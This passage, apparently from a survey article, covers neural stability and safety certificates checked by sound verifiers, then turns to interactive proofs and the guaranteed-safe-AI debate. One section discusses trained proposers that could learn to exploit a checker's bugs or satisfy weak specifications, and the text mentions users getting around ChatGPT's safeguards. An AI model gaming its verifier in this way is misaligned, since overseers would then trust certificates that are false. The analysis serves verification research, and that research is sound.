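This V is easy to check by hand but hard to find by adjusting its coefficients at sampled states. For their two-state example with the condition c₀ = c₁, Liu and Fitzsimmons prove that adding samples never solves the problem, because for any finite set of samples, some V with c₀ ≠ c₁ satisfies every sampled condition.

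With symbolic reduction, the linear-programming search solved all seven systems in the main test, including the six-state one in 0.35 seconds. Without the reduction, it failed on the systems with three, four and six states. SOSTOOLS also failed on the four- and six-state systems. For the six-state system, the V above and its −L_f V are both sums of squares, so a certificate existed and the failure came from the search or its settings.

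The method assumes that the dynamics are polynomial and that the claim covers the whole state space. On a bounded region, the highest-degree terms may not dominate, so only the rules for the lowest-degree terms still apply.

The same reduction also helps disprove stability. Finding a V that never increases and is lower at some state z than at the origin is enough, because the trajectory from z can then never converge to the origin. Z3 found such functions for random systems with up to ten states, in under a second each. Among 100 random eight-state systems of degree two, it disproved global asymptotic stability for 58. It proved stability for none of the random systems with three to eight states. Many of them may be unstable, but for degree three about half or more of the stability searches timed out, so those cases remain open.

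### Certificates built from subsystems

Large systems often consist of small ones with few connections, which makes it possible to check a certificate piece by piece. Suppose the subsystems form a ring and each has its own positive function V_i with

L_f V_i ≤ −V_i + 0.4(V_{i−1} + V_{i+1}).

Let V be the sum of all the V_i. When the inequalities are added, each V_i appears once with coefficient −1 and twice with coefficient 0.4, so L_f V ≤ −0.2V and the whole system is stable. With ten subsystems of two states each, every inequality involves only six variables, so at 20 cells per axis the check uses ten grids of 64 million boxes instead of a single grid of about 10²⁶.

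The assumption is that the coupling is weak compared with each subsystem's own decay, which control theorists call a small-gain condition. A strongly coupled system can violate this condition and still be stable, as in

ẋ₁ = −x₁ + 2x₂,  ẋ₂ = −2x₁ − x₂.

With V₁ = x₁² and V₂ = x₂², the coupling terms 4x₁x₂ and −4x₁x₂ cancel in the sum, so L_f(V₁ + V₂) = −2(V₁ + V₂) and V₁ + V₂ is a valid certificate. Checking the subsystems separately cannot confirm this, because it bounds each coupling term by its worst case. The resulting bounds, L_f V₁ ≤ 2V₂ and L_f V₂ ≤ 2V₁, allow the sum to grow.

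### Monotone systems

The 13,659-state result relies on a different structure, monotonicity. A system with steps x → F(x) is monotone if raising any coordinate of x never lowers any coordinate of F(x). In a monotone traffic model, adding cars to one section of a road never reduces the traffic elsewhere. Alavi and colleagues also require the unsafe set to be closed upward: if a state is unsafe, so is every state with larger coordinates. This condition suits limits such as a maximum traffic density but not an obstacle in the middle of a room.

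In discrete time, a barrier certificate B must be nonnegative on the starting set and negative on the unsafe set, and it must satisfy B(F(x)) ≥ 0 whenever B(x) ≥ 0. Alavi and colleagues represent B with a network whose output never increases when an input coordinate rises. (Their own sign convention is the reverse.) A box of any dimension can then be checked using only its lower corner a and upper corner b. If B(a) < 0, then B is negative throughout the box and there is nothing to check. Otherwise it is enough that B(F(b)) ≥ 0, because F(x) ≤ F(b) for every x in the box, and so B(F(x)) ≥ B(F(b)).

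For example, suppose n tanks form a ring, and at each step the new level of a tank is half its old level plus 0.4 times its neighbour's. All levels start below 0.4, and any level above 0.6 is unsafe. If every level is 0.5, the next step lowers them all to 0.45. The update is monotone, so levels that are all at most 0.5 remain at most 0.5, and B = 0.5 − max(x₁, …, xₙ) is a valid certificate for any n.

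When a one-step condition is not enough, the method can use a K-step condition, which requires any K consecutive states with B ≥ 0 to be followed by another state with B ≥ 0. In the main scaling experiments, the number of samples is n + 3K + 1, where n is the number of state variables. A network of coupled oscillators with 13,659 state variables, connected like a power-grid test case, needed K = 2, 13,666 samples and 13 minutes. A traffic model with 1,000 state variables needed K = 50,000. A model of ribosomes moving along a strand of RNA, also with 1,000 state variables, took almost four hours with K = 5,000. Using K = 1 instead can require many more boxes, and a version of the traffic model with two state variables needed 103,000.

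These figures do not measure how well neural certificates scale in general, because the method relies on monotonicity. If the inputs are disturbances, the trajectory from the upper corner of the starting box under the largest disturbance stays above all the others. Simulating that trajectory therefore bounds all the others for the length of the simulation, and the certificate extends the guarantee to all later times. The comparison with Fossil in the same work is uneven because Fossil does not exploit monotonicity. Fossil failed to converge within 12 hours on a population model with three states, while the monotone method took ten seconds with 100 states.

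Alavi and colleagues prove that a monotone system with an upward-closed unsafe set is safe exactly when it has a monotone certificate. This does not guarantee that one of their networks can represent the certificate, because the one in the proof is a step function and their approximation theorem covers only continuous functions with bounded derivatives. They also tested two other monotone architectures, which produced no certificate within 12 hours on two of the large systems, but they do not conclude that those architectures cannot represent one.

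The guarantee also depends on monotonicity, which Alavi and colleagues assume from prior knowledge of the system because their method uses only simulator outputs. If the equations were available, a checker could confirm that a differentiable F is monotone on a box by proving that none of its partial derivatives is negative there.

Alavi and colleagues argue that restricting the method to monotone systems loses little generality, because any system can be embedded in a larger monotone one. A common embedding tracks an upper and a lower limit for each coordinate, but these limits can be far too loose. For example, a system that rotates the plane by 45° at each step keeps every state at the same distance from the origin, but the limits still widen. If they initially form a square, the smallest upright square that contains the rotated one is √2 times as wide. After ten steps, the limits are 32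 times as far apart as at the start.

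## The case for an untrusted prover with a sound verifier

Splitting the work between a proposer and a checker is meant to let an engineer rely on a certificate without trusting whatever produced it. The argument has five premises:

1. Every candidate that the checker accepts satisfies its proof obligations.
2. The obligations imply stability or safety for the equations.
3. The equations cover the real machine.
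4. Acceptance does not depend on how the proposer arrived at the candidate.
5. Enough stable or safe systems have certificates that a proposer can find and a checker can confirm.

We can conclude that a machine is stable or safe if a sound checker accepts the candidate certificate, the theorem is correct, and the equations cover the machine. It doesn't matter where the candidate came from. If the prover finds few valid certificates, the method is less useful because the engineer gets timeouts and rejections, but the checker still won't accept false certificates.

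### The checker, the theorem and the supply of certificates

Solvers and neural network verifiers have accepted false claims, but exact arithmetic or a small proof kernel removes most of that risk ("What an accepted certificate proves"). The theorem is the part of the argument least likely to be wrong. Lyapunov proved his more than a century ago, and Cao and colleagues used Lean to check that the obligations imply the property for each of their four kinds of task. The mistakes described in earlier sections came from applying the theorem to the wrong set of states, such as a box that trajectories can leave.

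Converse theorems show that large classes of stable systems have Lyapunov functions, but nobody can find and check all of these functions (see "Where the method stops scaling"). Researchers who can't get a strict certificate also have a reason to relax the obligations until a candidate passes, which can weaken the guarantee.

### Whether the equations cover the machine

No solver can check that the equations match the physical machine. An engineer who derives them from mechanics still has to measure masses and friction, and some machines have no usable equations. Several groups therefore learn the equations from data and account for the learning error in the proof.

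Zhou and colleagues, as described earlier, require V to decrease along a learned model φ of the unknown f with a margin β. Suppose every pair of state and input lies within a distance h of a sample. Over that distance, f changes by at most K_f·h and φ by at most K_φ·h, and at the sample itself the two differ by at most α. If the gradient of V is never longer than M, the true Lie derivative differs from the computed one by at most

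M·[(K_f + K_φ)·h + α].

V therefore decreases along the true system if β is larger than this error term. For a path-following vehicle, the reported values are K_f = 45, K_φ = 108, h = 0.0001, α = 0.007 and M = 4.43. The error term is then 0.0988, just below the chosen β of 0.1.

The proof depends on K_f, a bound on how fast the unknown f can change. Samples alone can't supply it, because f could have a narrow spike between two of them. In the vehicle experiment, Zhou and colleagues computed K_f from the derivatives of the true equations, which a user wouldn't have for an unknown system. They also assume the samples are exact. To prove convergence inside the small ball that dReal skips, they assume that the linear approximation at the origin is known and that its quadratic Lyapunov function covers the ball.

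The samples must also be very dense. Zhou and colleagues used 9 million for an oscillator with two states and no input. The vehicle has two states and one input. Covering its whole range at a distance of 0.0001 would take more than 4 trillion samples, so the reported h can hardly apply to every input.

*Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data* (Hu, Liu and Wang, 2026) needs far fewer samples because it assumes more about f, namely that f is a weighted sum of functions from a library the user supplies, with unknown weights. For a chaotic system with three states, the library has six functions, including the products x₁x₂ and x₁x₃. Enough varied samples determine the weights exactly if there is no noise. If there is noise of a known maximum size, the samples leave a range of possible weights, and V must decrease for all of them.

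Suppose the system is ẋ = ax + u, and the data show that a lies between 0.9 and 1.1. With the controller u = −2x and V = x², the Lie derivative is 2(a − 2)x², which is at most −1.8x² for every such a. The uncertainty in ẋ shrinks in proportion to x, so V can decrease all the way to the origin. A fixed margin such as β does not allow this.

The weakness is that the library may omit a term in the true dynamics. If the true system is ẋ = 0.5x + 0.5x³ + u, a measurement at x = 1 gives the same result as the model with a = 1. The controller then produces ẋ = −1.5x + 0.5x³, and every trajectory that starts beyond √3 diverges, although the certificate implied convergence from every starting point. A second measurement at x = 2 would reveal that a term is missing, because the state would change at a rate of 5 instead of about 2 with the input off. However, no finite number of samples can confirm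 that the library contains every term it needs.

Hu and colleagues certified a controller for a simulated pendulum from 50 samples, with an error of up to 0.01 in each measured rate of change. dReal checked the states outside a ball of radius 0.05 in rescaled coordinates, and a quadratic Lyapunov function covered the inside. The argument for the inside needs a bound on the curvature of the equations, which Hu and colleagues estimate as the largest value at sampled states. The computed condition would still hold if the true bound were up to about four times that estimate. But that condition covers only the ball, and a trajectory may leave the ball on its way to the origin, so the printed argument has a gap.

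The certificate accounts for noise in the data but not for disturbances, such as a gust of wind, while the controller is running. It also assumes the machine has not changed since the data were collected.

Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Nonlinear Systems with Unstructured Uncertainties*, treat the whole difference between model and machine as a bounded disturbance d and prove the weaker property that the state ends up near the equilibrium but need not reach it. If V falls at a rate of at least κ‖x‖² in the model and its gradient is at most L, V still falls on the machine wherever κ‖x‖² > L‖d‖. With κ = 1, L = 2 and ‖d‖ ≤ 0.02, V falls everywhere more than 0.2 from the equilibrium. The proof requires a bound on d throughout the region. Wei and colleagues ran the formal check only in a simplified setting because dReal could handle only networks of limited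 size.

*Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) describes a different approach, by Rickard, Abate and Margellos, that uses no equations. It replaces the SMT solver with a statistical guarantee derived from the training samples. This guarantee limits how often the certificate is likely to fail on new samples from the same source, but it does not rule out failure at a particular state.

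### What a proposer could exploit

If a checker is exactly sound, no proposer, careless or hostile, can get a false certificate accepted. But if the checker has even a rare bug, the share of accepted certificates that are false depends heavily on the proposer. Suppose a checker accepts every valid candidate and one in a thousand invalid ones. If half of all candidates are valid, about 0.1 percent of the accepted ones are wrong. If only one candidate in ten thousand is valid, about ten invalid candidates pass for each valid one, so 91 percent of the accepted ones are wrong.

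This calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are random with respect to the proposer. A proposer trained on the checker's decisions might learn to produce the candidates that trigger the bug.

Szász and colleagues deliberately built such exploits using rounding, and Tobler and colleagues did so using an altered network. In an accidental case, Wu and colleagues' training on a six-state aircraft succeeded only while a coding error weakened the check, though nothing suggests that the training searched for the loophole.

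Training can also produce the weakest claim that passes verification. Hu and colleagues note that if the required rate of decrease is trainable, training tends to push it toward zero, so they propose an extra term that rewards a faster rate. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* likewise adds a loss term to keep the region of attraction from shrinking to almost nothing, since a Lyapunov function can be valid on a region too small to be useful. Requiring the region to contain given starting states, as LLM2Cert does, prevents this.

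A weak specification has a similar effect. One BarrierBench problem did not include the limits of real motors, so a controller that relied on unlimited inputs counted as correct. A robot that never moves would also satisfy a specification that only forbids collisions.

A proposer trained for long enough against one checker might discover the checker's numerical bugs, but this is a conjecture, and none of the experiments in earlier sections reported it. The method of Zou and colleagues would make such bugs harder to discover, because it trains against a falsifier and uses dReal only for the final check. A candidate that exploits the falsifier still fails unless dReal accepts it. Rechecking certificates with a program that shares no code with the original checker and was not used in training would add protection.

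### Interactive proofs and self-proving models

Complexity theorists have studied untrusted provers since 1985, when Goldwasser and others introduced interactive proofs. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) describes the setup, in which a prover with unlimited computing power exchanges messages with a verifier that runs in polynomial time and can use random numbers. Completeness and soundness here apply to statements instead of candidates. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of any true statement, and soundness means that no prover can convince it of a false one, with a small probability of error allowed in both cases. Soundness holds even if the prover is dishonest, and the case for learned certificates relies on the same idea.

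The verifier must also do less work than the prover. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires checking to take less work than any known way of computing the answer. By that standard, V alone is usually not a proof. Someone who receives only V has to search the whole region for violations, which can take longer than finding V did. Ahmadi's hardness proof is an extreme case, where the candidate is obvious and all the difficulty is in checking it.

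V, together with exact rational Gram matrices for V and −L_f V, is a short proof. For a polynomial of degree six in ten states, the checker confirms that the entries of its Gram matrix reproduce the polynomial's coefficients, then uses about 8 million exact arithmetic operations to confirm that the matrix is positive definite. This is far less work than searching the 10¹³ boxes of a uniform grid.

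A Lean proof serves the same purpose for formulas that contain sines or exponentials. The record of a branch-and-bound search is also a proof, but it can be as long as the search, which means billions of boxes for the lidar quadrotor. Computer algebra already divides the work this way. *Proof-of-work certificates that can be efficiently computed in the cloud* (2018) describes systems that carry out a complex calculation and leave a proof assistant only to verify the resulting certificate.

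In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) apply interactive proofs to machine learning. A model's average accuracy gives no guarantee for any particular input, so they train the model to prove to a fixed verification algorithm that each answer is correct. They call a model self-proving if, with high probability over inputs from a given distribution, it gives a correct answer and convinces the verifier.

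In one experiment, researchers trained a transformer to compute greatest common divisors and prove the results. Such results can have very short proofs. To prove that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, it is enough to show that 6 divides both numbers and that 6 = 3·30 − 84. The equation implies that every common divisor of 84 and 30 also divides 6, so none can be larger.

A sound verifier accepts only correct answers, whatever the input, so a user can rely on an accepted answer even if the model often fails on other inputs. For example, LLM2Cert's success rate of 77 percent is an average over a particular benchmark. Each accepted certificate is a claim about one system, so failures on other systems do not make it less certain.

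Amit and colleagues analyse two training methods in the published version of the work, *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* (2025). Transcript learning trains the model on records of interactions that the verifier accepted. Reinforcement learning from verifier feedback trains it by simulating interactions with the verifier. Alfarano and colleagues' training on solved examples resembles transcript learning, although their examples contain V but no proof. Zou and colleagues' method is closer to reinforcement learning from verifier feedback, but its reward comes from a falsifier that can miss violations.

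*Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024) points out that self-proving models depend on a hand-designed verifier. For stability and safety, the designer can take the exact conditions to check from Lyapunov's theorem and its barrier counterpart, but most other tasks have no such theorem.

### The dispute over AI systems

Abate uses the term "neural proof" for a trained certificate combined with a proof rule, a theorem that gives the conditions the certificate must satisfy. He considers it unintuitive to pair an imprecise learner with a formal verifier but finds that this works on many problems. Proof rules also exist beyond control theory. For example, one can prove that a program terminates by finding a quantity that falls at every step and has a minimum. For systems with randomness, related functions need only decrease on average. Abate sees an "acute need for scalable solutions" and does not claim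 that the method is ready for large systems.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024, with Abate as a co-author) proposes extending the pattern to AI systems in general. The proposal has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a checkable guarantee. In a control problem, these correspond to the equations, the required property and the checker.

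They argue that testing can't provide enough assurance for systems that could do great harm. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They use bridges to show what theory can add. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to below 0.4 percent per decade.

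The main objection is that nobody can specify most of what people want from an AI system precisely enough to verify it. The rule that a drone must stay out of a certain region is easy to write as an inequality, but "do not harm anyone" requires definitions of harm and causation, and a model of every way an action could cause harm. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* argues that physics, chemistry and biology lack complete symbolic rules, and that even with such rules, accurate enough data about the starting conditions would be very hard to get. *Formal Verification is Overrated* adds that some proposals would need something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

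Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm and causation are hard to formalize. They point to existing theoretical definitions and to narrower ones for particular settings, and suggest using several specifications at once. This helps if each specification covers cases the others miss, but not with a harm they all omit. They also allow the guarantee to be an upper bound on the probability of harm instead of a proof that it can never happen.

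They argue that a world model can handle incomplete science by being conservative, meaning that it includes everything that might happen without predicting what will. In the system ẋ = −x + d, for example, if the unknown effects d never exceed 0.5 in size, a state that starts between −0.5 and 0.5 stays there, whatever causes d. But someone has to justify the bound. If the only defensible bound is 2, the model allows states near 2, so it can't be used to prove that the state stays below 1. The sceptics argue that in biology, any defensible bound may be too loose to prove anything useful.

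Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that the limits on specifying correct behaviour are theoretical as well as practical, and reports a proof that even simplified forms of semantic self-verification are NP-complete. That result alone doesn't rule out an untrusted prover, because every "yes" answer to a problem in NP has a short proof that the prover can search for and the verifier can check quickly. If "yes" means that the system is safe, these are proofs of safety. But if it means that a violation exists, they are counterexamples, and a safe system may have no short proof of safety.

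There is more agreement about software with exact specifications. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports using AI to write formally verified software, but not as a replacement for work on the safety of generally capable systems, partly on the grounds that such a replacement would be uncompetitive. The whole argument can hold for software with an exact specification, but verifying that software does not make a general AI system's other behaviour easier to specify.

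Without an exact specification, a person or another trained model has to judge the output. *Neural Interactive Proofs* studies learned verifiers, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) considers a fallible person who questions a language model. A verifier that can be wrong may still be useful, but its error rate depends on the prover. If the prover is trained to convince the verifier, error rates measured with earlier provers may no longer apply.
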